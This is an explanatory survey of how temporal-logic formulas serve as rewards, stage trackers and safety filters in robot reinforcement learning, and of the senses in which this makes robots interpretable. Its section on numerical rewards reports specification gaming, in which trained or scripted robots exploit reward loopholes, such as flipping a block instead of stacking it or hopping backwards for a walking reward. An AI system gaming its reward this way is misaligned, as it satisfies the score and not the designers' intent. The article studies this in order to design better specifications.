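# Temporal-logic specifications as readable descriptions of what a reinforcement-learning robot is doing

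## Robot learning, temporal logic and the meanings of interpretability

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating conditions on how events unfold in time, such as "eventually reach the charging station" or "never enter the stairwell". Computer scientists developed it for checking software, and roboticists later adopted it. Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have combined the two by writing a robot's task as a temporal-logic formula and deriving the training score from it. They hoped this would speed up training and make robots easier to understand, since a person who can read the formula might know what the robot is doing and what it still has to do.

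Whether people can understand what such a robot is doing depends on whether the formula includes everything its writer wanted, whether the trained robot satisfies it, and whether people read it correctly. Even a precise formula can leave out something its writer wanted. Evidence on one of these three points doesn't settle the other two.

### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning treats a robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in some state, such as the robot's joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and the robot takes an action, such as setting a velocity for each joint. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that picks an action from the current state, and in present-day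 robotics it is usually a neural network. One run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the robot passes through, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The robot starts without the transition probabilities or the reward function and learns only from the outcomes of its own attempts.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a home-cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. It receives positive rewards for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The purpose of these rewards is easy to see when there is only one object and one destination, but harder to see when a task has several steps.

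### Why numerical rewards are hard to read and easy to exploit

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) trained a Baxter robot to put a slice of bread into a toaster. For comparison, they wrote a conventional reward by hand. At each step, this reward subtracted c₁ times the distance from the robot's hand to the slot, added c₂ times the distance from the hand to the toaster, and subtracted c₃ times the gripper's opening, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 100 (open). Once the hand was within 3 cm of the slot, the last term penalised a closed gripper instead.

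The task would be hard to recover from this expression alone. The slot belongs to the toaster, so the first two terms conflict, and the balance between them depends on c₁ and c₂. Li and colleagues point out that if c₁ is much larger than the other two coefficients, the reward depends almost entirely on reaching the slot and very little on opening the gripper at the right moment. Much of the expression's meaning depends on the three coefficients, which the researchers tuned by hand.

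Tuning of this kind is common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors explained how they arrived at their rewards. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the policy looked satisfactory. Language models now write many reward functions, but the form has hardly changed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, found that most of the generated rewards are still weighted sums and that later rounds of revision mainly tune the coefficients.

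A designer could avoid the weights by rewarding only the finished task, but a robot acting at random almost never finishes a long task, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. In the block-stacking experiments of *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a reward for completion alone did not produce a policy for the full task, and the researchers added rewards for intermediate stages.

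Each term added to a reward also gives the robot something to exploit. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an example from the stacking work. The robot was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The 2026 benchmark contains newer cases. Its researchers scripted one humanoid to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both collected rewards comparable to those of high-scoring trained policies on tasks meant to teach walking and crawling. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Dharna and colleagues write that experienced researchers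 expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes.

### Tasks that depend on the past

Even perfectly chosen weights would leave another difficulty. In the standard model, a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, but whether a robot has followed the instruction "Go to the office only after fetching coffee" depends on what happened earlier.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) sets this task in a small grid world where the state is the robot's position. The robot starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and walks down two cells to the office at (4, 4), where it earns a reward of 1. A robot that walks straight down from (4, 6) reaches the office with the same last move but should earn nothing. The reward is non-Markovian because it can't be computed from the robot's current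 position and move alone.

Ignoring the problem can lead a robot to learn the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee only on request, but whose state holds no record of earlier requests. It may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. In the grid-world example, one extra bit for "has fetched coffee" is enough. The toaster reward used the same kind of memory to record whether the hand had already been near the slot.

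The designer must work out what to remember. Doing without memory also has a theoretical limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of defining a task and proves that, for each of them, no Markov reward can express the task in some combinations of task and environment. Where a suitable reward does exist, the paper's algorithms construct it efficiently.

### Predicates and temporal operators

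Temporal logic starts from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the current state. For example, "the gripper is within 2 cm of the cup" can be written as d < 2, where d is the distance in centimetres. Ordinary logic joins predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒). Temporal operators then specify when these conditions must hold along a trajectory.

| Operator | Robot sentence | Formula |
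|---|---|---|
| Eventually (F) | At some step the gripper comes within 2 cm of the cup. | F(d < 2) |
| Always (G) | The arm never touches the grill. | G ¬grill |
| Next (X) | One step from now the gripper is open. | X open |
| Until (U) | The gripper stays closed until the hand reaches the slot, and the hand does reach it. | closed U slot |
| Then (T) | The hand visits the cup and, at some later step, the tray. | cup T tray |

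Nested formulas can describe longer tasks. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses the formula F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F C)) ∧ G ¬D, which requires visits to A, B and C in that order, each at a later step than the one before, and forbids D throughout.

The formula allows an early visit to C, so a robot that goes to C, A, B and then C again satisfies it. "B only after A" needs another clause, (¬B) U A, which keeps the robot out of B until it has reached A. When Li and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in strict order, they wrote the sequence and added clauses against visiting green or blue before red, visiting blue before green, returning to any goal, and hitting the obstacles. An English speaker would say "red, green, blue, and avoid the obstacles" and expect the listener to infer the other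 clauses.

Definitions also differ between papers. In the 2016 paper, "A then B" holds if B occurs at some step and A occurs at any earlier step. *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) defines "then" as A ∧ X F B, which requires A at the step where evaluation begins. A robot that starts in an empty corridor, goes to A and then goes to B satisfies the earlier definition but not the later one, unless the writer puts "eventually" in front of the formula.

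Experts can make mistakes with such details too. The 2019 paper gives the example G(s < 8) ∧ F(s < 4) ∧ X F(s > 6) and explains it as s falling below 4 at some point and later rising above 6. By the usual convention, F applies only to the bracketed expression right after it, so the printed formula doesn't require the two events to happen in that order. The trajectory 5, 7, 3 satisfies it, although s never exceeds 6 after dropping below 4. The formula would need F((s < 4) ∧ X F(s > 6)) to require the intended order.

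With these operators, the toaster task becomes

G ¬(table ∨ toaster) ∧ F slot ∧ (closed U slot) ∧ G(slot ⇒ X G open).

Under the formula, the hand never hits the table or the toaster, and it eventually reaches the slot. The gripper stays closed until then and stays open from the next step onwards. Each clause corresponds to a sentence, and there are no coefficients to weigh. But nothing in the formula represents the bread, because the researchers chose not to track the slice, so a robot that performed the whole movement empty-handed would satisfy every clause.

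A careless formula such as "eventually the red block's bottom face is high" would have the same loophole as the reward and would also accept the flipped block. But the logic provides an obvious place for a repair. Krakovna and colleagues list the missing conditions, that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. A designer still has to think of such conditions, but can then join them to the formula with "and" without retuning anything.

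### Four logics and where they came from

Four versions of temporal logic recur in work on robot learning.

- Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". It applies to infinite trajectories and uses atomic propositions, which are bare true-or-false labels on states.
- LTLf is LTL for finite trajectories. It keeps the true-or-false labels and has no built-in measure of how well a trajectory satisfies a formula.
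- Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to real-valued signals. Its predicates compare a quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals, as in "within 5 to 10 seconds".
- Truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) applies to finite trajectories of any length, uses predicates on real-valued states, leaves time limits optional and includes a numerical measure of satisfaction.

An LTL formula can change meaning when it is evaluated on finite instead of infinite trajectories. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, written G F office₁ ∧ G F office₂ in LTL. On a finite trajectory, "always eventually in office 1" holds only if the robot is in office 1 at the last step. The full formula therefore requires the robot to finish in both offices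 at once, so no finite run can satisfy it.

Li and colleagues gave time limits as their main reason for not simply using STL. A robot that puts a beer in the fridge has to open the door, place the bottle and close the door, but how many seconds each step takes matters little. A designer who must set a deadline for every step may pick one that the hardware cannot meet. This is less of a problem in the version of STL that Manganaris and colleagues present, where an interval may extend to infinity.

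Manganaris and colleagues trace linear temporal logic (LTL) to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and describe how it became a standard tool for stating what a program must do and checking that it does so. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 for physical systems with continuously varying quantities. By 2009, roboticists were automatically generating controllers from temporal-logic specifications, using conventional planning without learning.

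Temporal logic was used for rewards before the robot work. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) credits Bacchus and colleagues with using it in 1996 for rewards that depend on a sequence of events. The same paper argues that rewards work very well for controlling behaviour but describe it poorly, because the right numbers change with the environment, and it proposes a logic as an intermediate layer. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues trained policies on LTL formulas by pairing the robot's state with the state of an automaton, a finite graph of task stages. In 2016 Aksaray and colleagues used STL and a state that stores the most recent steps. Both methods worked with discrete states and actions. TLTL, also proposed in 2016, works with the continuous states and actions that a real arm needs, and its reward is a measure of how well the formula is satisfied.

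### Robustness

That measure is robustness. Positive robustness means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative robustness that it violates it; the size of the number gives the margin. The definition is recursive, so the value of a long formula follows from the values of its parts:

- For a predicate f(s) < c, robustness is c − f(s) at the current step.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the minimum of the two values.
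- For "or", take the maximum of the two values.
- For "always", take the minimum over the current step and all later ones.
- For "eventually", take the maximum over the same steps.

"Until" and "then" combine these rules. For "φ until ψ", each step at which ψ might occur gets a score, which is the smaller of ψ's value at that step and the lowest value of φ at any earlier step. The formula's value is the highest of these scores. "Then" is calculated the same way, but with the highest earlier value of φ instead of the lowest.

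Suppose a gripper's distance d from a cup is 8, 5, 1 and 4 centimetres at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the operators range over the half-open interval [0, 4), which includes step 0 but not step 4, they cover all four measurements.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Robustness of d < 2, which is 2 − d | −6 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Robustness of d < 10, which is 10 − d | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

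"Eventually within 2 cm", F(d < 2), has robustness 1, the largest entry in its row. "Always within 10 cm", G(d < 10), has robustness 2, the smallest entry in its row. Their conjunction has robustness min(1, 2) = 1. "Never within 2 cm", ¬F(d < 2), has robustness −1. For "Eventually come within 2 cm and stay there", F G(d < 2), the worst values of 2 − d from each step onwards are −6, −3, −2 and −2, and the robustness is the best of these, −2. The gripper reached the cup but drifted off, and ended 2 cm too far away.

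The 2016 paper indexes trajectories inconsistently. It defines a trajectory from time t to t + k as including the last state, but its operators range over a half-open interval that excludes that state. Its worked example follows the half-open convention, treating the two numbers 11 and 5 as a trajectory from 0 to 2, which gives F(s < 10) a robustness of max(−1, 5) = 5.

Robustness is calculated with minimums and maximums, so only one clause at a time determines the value of a conjunction, and improving the others leaves it unchanged. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because training concentrates on the current bottleneck. The value also depends on the units used in each clause. Distances in metres and a gripper scale from 0 to 100 are not comparable, so they rescaled the gripper values by hand, which brings back a little of the tuning that the formula was meant to remove. The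 robustness of a whole task is available only when the run is over, a drawback that later work addressed by compiling formulas into automata.

### What "interpretable" refers to

Researchers apply the word "interpretable" to robots trained in this way, and they use it for at least four different things.

In the most modest sense, a reward is interpretable if a person can read what it was derived from. Li and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, define interpretability of rewards as "easily understanding what the reward function represents and knowing how to improve it". A robustness reward plausibly meets this definition. The nested minima and maxima for the toaster task fill several lines, but a computer generates them from a four-clause formula, and a designer who dislikes the result knows which clause to edit.

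In another sense, a robot's plan is interpretable if a person can name its current step. Someone watching the coffee robot in the corridor can't tell from its position whether it is still going to the machine or already going to the office. The task already requires the robot to have a memory, and an observer can read the current step from it if its contents have meaningful names. An automaton compiled from the formula provides such a memory.

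Interpretability can also mean a policy whose motions a person can explain. The toaster robot used 21 measurements to choose seven joint velocities and a gripper position twenty times a second. The formula constrains where the hand may go and when the gripper may open, but many combinations of joint movements satisfy it. Explaining why the elbow swung out to the left therefore requires understanding the policy, and a neural-network policy is as opaque with a temporal-logic reward as with any other. Li and colleagues concede that analysing the network can be a challenge. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers on making agents understandable and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of behaviour or a single action. He also notes that the field has no agreed classification, which helps to explain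 why "interpretability" has so many meanings.

Finally, a description can be interpretable if a person can predict behaviour from it. This is the most demanding sense, because the policy has to comply with the formula and the reader has to draw the right consequences from it. Li and colleagues considered their language easy to interpret because it closely resembles plain English. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested people instead and concluded that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently human-interpretable.

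*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws similar boundaries. It separates interpretable inputs, interpretable models of the environment and of the task, and interpretable decision-making, and it places temporal logic with the models of the task, not with the policies. It rates LTL and TLTL task descriptions as "simulatable", meaning that a human could work through them by hand. The survey explains that simulatability depends on size, so a very deep decision tree lacks it, while a network with a handful of nodes may have it. The survey mostly takes the system designer's point of view, though it acknowledges that an end user or a legislator may find different things intelligible. Its rating therefore supports the claim that a designer can trace the reward and follow the plan. It is weak evidence that a bystander could predict the robot's behavior, and it does not apply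 to the network that moves the arm.

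## How a formula becomes a list of steps, a reward and a safety check

Li and colleagues (2019) describe a procedure for training a robot from a TLTL formula. Software compiles the formula into an automaton whose states are the stages of the task. The conditions for leaving a stage provide the reward, and the conditions that would ruin the task provide limits on the robot's actions. A person can also use the automaton to see which stage the robot has reached and what is left to do.

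They explain the procedure with a navigation task. A robot moves around a flat area containing regions A, B and C and an obstacle D. It must visit A or B and then C, without entering C too early and without ever entering D:

(F A ∨ F B) ∧ F C ∧ (¬C U (A ∨ B)) ∧ G ¬D.

The "until" clause sets the order. Without it, a robot could visit C first and A afterwards.

Let each region be a disc of radius 1, with A centred at (3, 0), B at (0, 6), C at (6, 0) and D at (3, 4). No two discs overlap. The predicate A means that the robot is less than 1 unit from A's centre, so the predicate's robustness is 1 minus the robot's distance from that centre. The other three predicates are defined the same way.

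### Knowledge bases and templates

Before compiling the task formula, the designer joins it with "and" to a knowledge base, a set of statements that should hold at every step of any task. In the paper, for example, the gripper cannot be open and closed at the same time, and the robot's hand must stay inside a safe region. The designer writes these statements once and reuses them.

The formal definition assumes that every trajectory satisfies the knowledge base. This holds for the statement that the gripper is never open and closed at once, because that is physically impossible. But a robot can leave its safe region, so the statement that it stays there must be enforced.

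Software then checks whether the task is compatible with the knowledge base. A task that requires the gripper to be open and closed at the same step fails the check, so the designer finds the error before spending hours on training. The check works on symbols and ignores geometry, so it can miss an impossible task. If C lay entirely inside D, no robot could visit C while avoiding D, but the formula would pass unless the knowledge base also contained "anything in C is in D".

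Templates keep long tasks manageable. A template is a formula with a name and blanks to fill in, which the designer can use as a building block in larger formulas. The template Grasped takes the hand's current pose (its position and orientation) and a goal pose. It requires the hand to reach the goal pose with the gripper open, requires the gripper to close eventually, and forbids closing it any earlier:

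F(reached ∧ open) ∧ F closed ∧ (¬closed U (reached ∧ open)).

### Compiling the automaton

The compiler turns the combined formula into a finite-state predicate automaton (FSPA). This is a graph with an initial state, one or more final states for a completed task, and trap states from which the robot can no longer complete it. Each edge has a guard, a condition built from predicates with "and", "or" and "not". The paper lists these guards for the navigation task:

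| From | To | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | q₁ | (A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D) |
| q₀ | final | (A ∧ C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B ∧ C ∧ ¬D) |
| q₀ | trap | C ∨ D |
| q₁ | final | C ∧ ¬D |
| q₁ | trap | D |

At each step, software computes the robustness of every guard on the edges leaving the automaton's current state. If any are positive, the automaton takes the edge with the highest value. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

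The edge from q₀ directly to the final state applies when the robot is in A and C at once. The formula allows this because "not C until A" restricts only the steps before A. The printed guard for the trap state is also true in that case, so the two guards conflict. The same applies when the robot is in B and C at once. Neither case can occur when the discs are separate, and adding "C overlaps neither A nor B" to the knowledge base would let the compiler delete the edge.

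Li and colleagues show this kind of pruning on Grasped, whose automaton has a similar shape. One edge leads from the start to a middle stage when the hand is at the goal with the gripper open. Another leads directly from the start to the end, but its guard requires the gripper to be both open and closed while the hand is at the goal. After the designer adds the rule "the gripper cannot be both open and closed", that guard is a contradiction and the edge disappears. The only remaining route is to approach with an open gripper and then close it. The safe-region rule instead lengthens every guard by adding a condition.

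The states have only labels such as q₀, but a person or a program can use the guards to describe them. The guards that lead onwards show the current step, those that lead to a trap state show what is forbidden now, and those further along show what remains to be done.

| Stage | What a person would read |
|---|---|
| q₀ | Go to A or B. Stay out of C and D for now. C remains after this. |
| q₁ | Go to C. Stay out of D. Nothing remains after this. |
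| final | The task is complete. |
| trap | The robot entered D, or entered C too early. It can no longer complete the task. |

None of the printed guards leads out of the final state, so the automaton stops checking for D once the robot reaches C, even though "always avoid D" still applies for the rest of the run. Ending the run at C removes the discrepancy.

### The product MDP

The robot's next move should depend on both its position and its stage in the task. At (4.5, 0), halfway between A and C, a robot in stage q₀ should go left to A, while one in stage q₁ should go right to C. Li and colleagues therefore train the policy on a product MDP, where each state pairs a physical state with an automaton state, and give the policy both as input. The automaton state records the robot's stage, so the reward can depend on the current pair alone.

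Because the stage exists only in software, a trainer can set it to anything. Li and colleagues start each training run at a random stage, so the robot can practise the end of a task before it has mastered the beginning. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique from work on reward machines. The technique recalculates the reward for one recorded movement as if the robot had been in each of the other stages, so a single physical step yields a training example for every stage.

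### A reward from the next guard

The reward measures how close the robot is to leaving its current stage in an allowed direction. It is calculated as follows:

1. Take the guards on all edges that lead to a different state, leaving out trap states.
2. Write them as a list of alternatives, each of which is a list of conditions that must hold together.
3. For each alternative, take the minimum robustness of its conditions.
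4. Take the maximum over the alternatives.

In stage q₀, the two onward guards together simplify to (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ (B ∧ ¬D). At (0, 0) the robot is 3 units from A's centre, 6 from B's and 5 from D's. The robustness of A is 1 − 3 = −2, that of B is 1 − 6 = −5, and that of ¬D is 5 − 1 = 4. A ∧ ¬D therefore scores min(−2, 4) = −2 and B ∧ ¬D scores min(−5, 4) = −5. The reward is the larger of the two, −2.

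The table shows a robot moving right along the horizontal axis. The reward in each row is the value of the best alternative under that stage's guard.

| Position | Stage | Condition that sets the value | Guard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | q₀ | A | −2 |
| (1, 0) | q₀ | A | −1 |
| (2.5, 0) | q₀ | A | +0.5 |
| (2.5, 0) | q₁ | C | −2.5 |
| (4, 0) | q₁ | C | −1 |
| (5.5, 0) | q₁ | C | +0.5 |

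At (2.5, 0) the robot is inside A, so the guard's value becomes positive and the stage changes. The new guard is C ∧ ¬D, and the robot is 3.5 units from C's centre, so the value falls to −2.5. Someone who watched only this number would see a sudden setback just as the robot completed the first half of its task. The name of the stage is a much better guide to progress than the reward. This example does not show whether a robot that maximises the sum of such rewards will complete the task.

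Guards contain no temporal operators, so software can evaluate them at a single step and give the robot feedback after every action, not just at the end of a run.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is also greedy, meaning that it depends only on the next transition. At (0, 3) the robot is 3 units from the centre of B and 4.2 from the centre of A, so the reward favours B. But the whole route to the centre of C is about 7.2 units via A and at least 11.5 via B. Training maximises the total reward over a run, so the policy may still learn to choose A. A person who reads "go to A or B" can't tell from the stage alone which one the robot will choose. Li and colleagues add that the greedy reward may work poorly for automata with loops between stages, and suggest a different form of reward for those.

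With these guards, the prohibition on D has little effect on the reward. Suppose the robot has visited B and drives in a straight line from B's centre to C's centre, which takes it through D. At (2.5, 3.5), well inside the obstacle, "not D" has robustness −0.3 and C has robustness −3.9. The minimum is C's −3.9, and it keeps rising as the robot drives on through D. The robot therefore receives no penalty for driving through D as long as C is far away.

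In an earlier version of the method, *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, Li and Belta (2019) instead added a second term for staying out of trap states, multiplied it by a weight, and used the smaller of the two terms as the reward. At (2.5, 3.5), the prohibition determines the reward only if the weight is above 13, so the designer again has a coefficient to tune. Li and Belta also note that a penalty can't prevent violations during training, since the robot has to enter the trap state to learn about it. Both papers use a separate safety filter to keep the robot out.

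### Conditions that the robot cannot influence

Some guards depend on people or objects other than the robot. In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, one robot arm prepares hot dogs and another serves them. The serving arm must wait until a hot dog is ready and a customer has arrived. If the customer's presence counted towards the reward, the serving arm would receive rewards and penalties unrelated to its actions.

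The method therefore has the designer sort predicates into two groups, actionable and non-actionable. A predicate is actionable if the robot has some action that increases the predicate's robustness, so "the hand has grasped the cup" is actionable, for example, but "a customer is present" is not. The automaton uses both groups to decide when to change stage, but the reward is meant to reflect only the actionable ones. If a stage has no actionable conditions for leaving it, the reward is minus the size of the robot's action, so the robot does best by keeping still. An observer can then tell that a robot standing motionless in such a stage is waiting and has not broken down.

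The printed reward formula doesn't quite match this description. It multiplies the robustness of a non-actionable predicate, such as "customer present", by zero. In a guard that combines "customer present" with "hand at the plate", the minimum includes that zero, so the reward can never exceed 0 however well the hand is placed. Leaving the non-actionable predicate out of the minimum would give the intended result.

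### Guards as safety constraints

A robot that has not yet reached C has not satisfied its formula but still can, whereas entering D violates the formula permanently. Li and Belta introduced trap states to represent this difference because the automata they started from had no way to mark a violation. Each guard on an edge into a trap state describes what the robot must not do at that stage, and the method turns this guard into a constraint on the robot's actions.

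The tool for this is a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the robot's state that is positive in the safe region. For obstacle D, h is the distance to D's centre minus 1. The filter lets the robot approach the boundary only gradually. In the form that Li and colleagues use, an action is acceptable if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the policy's action fails this test, the filter finds the smallest correction that makes it pass.

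Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot is at (1, 4), directly to the left of D, where h = 1. The policy proposes a move to (1.8, 4), where h would be 0.2. The next state must have h of at least 0.5, so the filter shortens the move by 0.3 and the robot goes to (1.5, 4). On the following step h must be at least 0.25. The robot can halve its remaining margin at every step without using it up. If the policy keeps heading straight for D, the robot almost stops in front of it. The policy still has to learn the detour, because the filter doesn't plan a way round the obstacle.

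The constraints change with the stage. In stage q₀ the trap guard is C ∨ D, and the filter keeps the robot out of both regions. Once the robot has visited A or B, the trap guard is just D, and the robot may enter C.

The filter applies only the prohibition that the robot is closest to breaking. On the way from (0, 0) to A, it guards against D until the robot passes x = 1.83, where C becomes nearer, and then it guards against C. Both regions are forbidden the whole time, so an observer should take the list of prohibitions from the automaton, not from the active constraint. Li and colleagues mention that a designer could apply all the constraints at once, which is safer overall but sometimes too restrictive.

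For trap guards that combine several conditions, the printed rule is stricter than necessary. A guard such as "gripper closed and hand over the grill" is false if either part is false, but the rule requires the robot to make every actionable part false. The robot would have to both keep its gripper open and stay away from the grill.

The filter needs a model of how commands move the robot, even though the policy learns without one. Li and colleagues use a simple linear model of the hand's position and the gripper. The filter also ignores predicates that the robot can't influence. If a violation depends only on what a customer does, no correction to the robot's action will prevent it.

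### Reward machines

Reward machines are a closely related way to track progress. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as an automaton that changes state according to which events have just occurred and outputs a reward. In one example, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations on the floor. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ ends the run with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration in either state ends it without a reward.

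A person can follow a reward machine's states as they would the stages of an FSPA. In the general definition, each state can have its own reward function, not just a number on each edge. By that definition, an FSPA with rewards from its guards is also a reward machine that software has derived from a formula.

Software can translate several specification languages into reward machines, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out. This largely removes the disadvantage Li and Belta saw in reward machines, that users have to design them by hand. Building a machine by hand gives the designer more freedom over the size of each reward, but that freedom can make the machine harder to read. Any reward that depends only on the current step fits into a machine with a single state. This includes a weighted sum of distances with hand-tuned coefficients, which is no easier to read as a reward machine.

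Readability also depends on how events are defined. A reward machine needs a labelling function, which is code that decides whether an event such as "at the coffee machine" has occurred. Olivieri and colleagues object that most research treats this code as a black box, which makes the formulas built on it less interpretable. If the code counts anywhere within three metres as "at the coffee machine", a reader can't tell that from the diagram. They name TLTL as an exception, because its predicates are explicit inequalities such as d < 2. Their own language goes further and lets a predicate combine different types of data. For example, a warehouse robot has picked up the right box if it is within a given distance of the shelf, the box has the identifier H123 and its weight is below 10, and all three conditions appear in the formula. Explicit definitions help the reader, but the robot's sensors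 can still mismeasure the distance or the weight.

When software compiles an LTLf formula into a reward machine, the machine normally gives a reward only for completing the task. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) describes monitors that give more frequent feedback. They store the running minimum or maximum of each part of a formula in registers, and use these to calculate a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1 at every step. In eleven of twelve test environments, robots and game characters trained this way completed more of the task than those trained with true-or-false monitors. In a pendulum task, average completion rose from 45% to 72%. The environments' own hand-written rewards still did better in nine of the twelve.

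These monitors give the robot better feedback, but a human observer can no longer read the steps of the task from their states. Adalat and Belardinelli show both types of monitor for the formula ¬a U (a ∧ F b), which requires a first visit to a and then a visit to b, possibly at the same step. In the true-or-false monitor, the three states mean "waiting for a", "waiting for b" and "done". In the new monitor, the states only mark the passage of time steps, and the registers hold all the information about progress.

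### Formula progression

Formula progression tracks a task by rewriting its formula after each step to describe what the robot still has to do, without building an automaton in advance. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (2025), an inspection robot must read a meter and then check a valve for rust. Once it has read the meter, the formula F(read_meter ∧ F check_rust_valve) becomes F check_rust_valve.

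Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use this method to train policies that can follow many different instructions. The rewriting rules are short:

- A predicate becomes "true" if it holds at the current step and "false" if it doesn't.
- For "not", "and" and "or", rewrite each part separately.
- "Next φ" becomes φ.
- "φ until ψ" becomes "ψ rewritten, or else φ rewritten and still φ until ψ".

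The rules for the other operators follow from these. "Eventually φ" stays unchanged until φ becomes true, then drops out of the formula. "Always φ" stays unchanged until φ becomes false, which makes the whole requirement false.

Applied to the navigation task, the rules give the same stages as the automaton:

| What has just happened | Formula that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (F A ∨ F B) ∧ F C ∧ (¬C U (A ∨ B)) ∧ G ¬D |
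| The robot entered A | F C ∧ G ¬D |
| The robot then entered C | G ¬D |
| The robot entered D, or entered C before A or B | false |

When the robot enters A, the clause "eventually A or eventually B" becomes true and disappears, and so does the "until" clause. The remaining formula, "eventually C, and always avoid D", exactly describes stage q₁. With progression, a person doesn't have to piece this description together from the guards.

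After the robot reaches C, the formula still requires it to avoid D. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false. On an unlimited trajectory, "always avoid D" can never become true, because the robot could still violate it at any later step, so the robot would not receive the reward of 1.

A designer can solve this by giving the prohibition an end. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, have a character in a game world that must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava. They write

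¬lava U (egg ∧ (¬lava U (pick ∧ (¬lava U door)))).

The character must avoid lava only until it reaches the door, at which point the whole formula becomes true. The English summary "never touch the lava" would be a slightly stronger rule. Pannacci and colleagues describe automata as an equivalent way to track progress, and give the automaton for this task alongside the formula.

An observer may need to know the remaining formula even when the current step is clear. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe two rooms whose doors lock behind the robot. Both contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The tasks "blue, then red" and "blue, then green" have the same current step, going to a blue square, but the robot must enter a different room for each. A policy that considered only the current step succeeded half the time, while one that received the whole remaining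 formula learned to solve both tasks. An observer who knows only the current step can likewise only guess which room the robot will enter.

### Labels for the states of an automaton

Automata can provide the same information if each state is labelled with the formula that remains. Traditional compilers only number the states. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer kind of compiler that labels each state with up to two formulas. The main formula is the remaining task, which the compiler obtains by progression.

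The other formula is necessary for tasks that repeat. "Visit the red zone again and again, forever" is written G F red, and progression never changes it, because the same task remains after every visit. A person who saw only this main formula for a patrolling robot would never see any progress. The compiler also tracks the inner task, "eventually red". When the robot completes it, the automaton records a success and starts the inner task again.

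Abate and colleagues designed the labels as input for the policy and did not test them on people. From each label they calculate numbers that the neural network can use. To calculate one of these, called trueness, they replace each temporal part of the formula with a true-or-false variable and find the fraction of combinations that make the whole formula true. "Eventually red, and eventually always yellow" is true for one of four combinations, so its trueness is 0.25. After the robot reaches red, only "eventually always yellow" is left, and the trueness rises to 0.5. Trueness can mislead if it is displayed as a progress bar, because "eventually red and never red" also has a trueness of 0.25, although no robot could satisfy it.

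### Why not signal temporal logic

In 2016, Li and colleagues rejected signal temporal logic (STL) mainly because designers would have to set time limits for every step. In 2019, Li and colleagues objected that STL has no automaton counterpart, so there are no stages to pair with the robot's state and no guards to turn into rewards or constraints. A reward based on STL robustness also depends on the whole trajectory, which rules out training algorithms that need a reward based on the current state. They also rejected LTL with ordinary automata because its true-or-false symbols don't measure how close the robot is to satisfying a guard.

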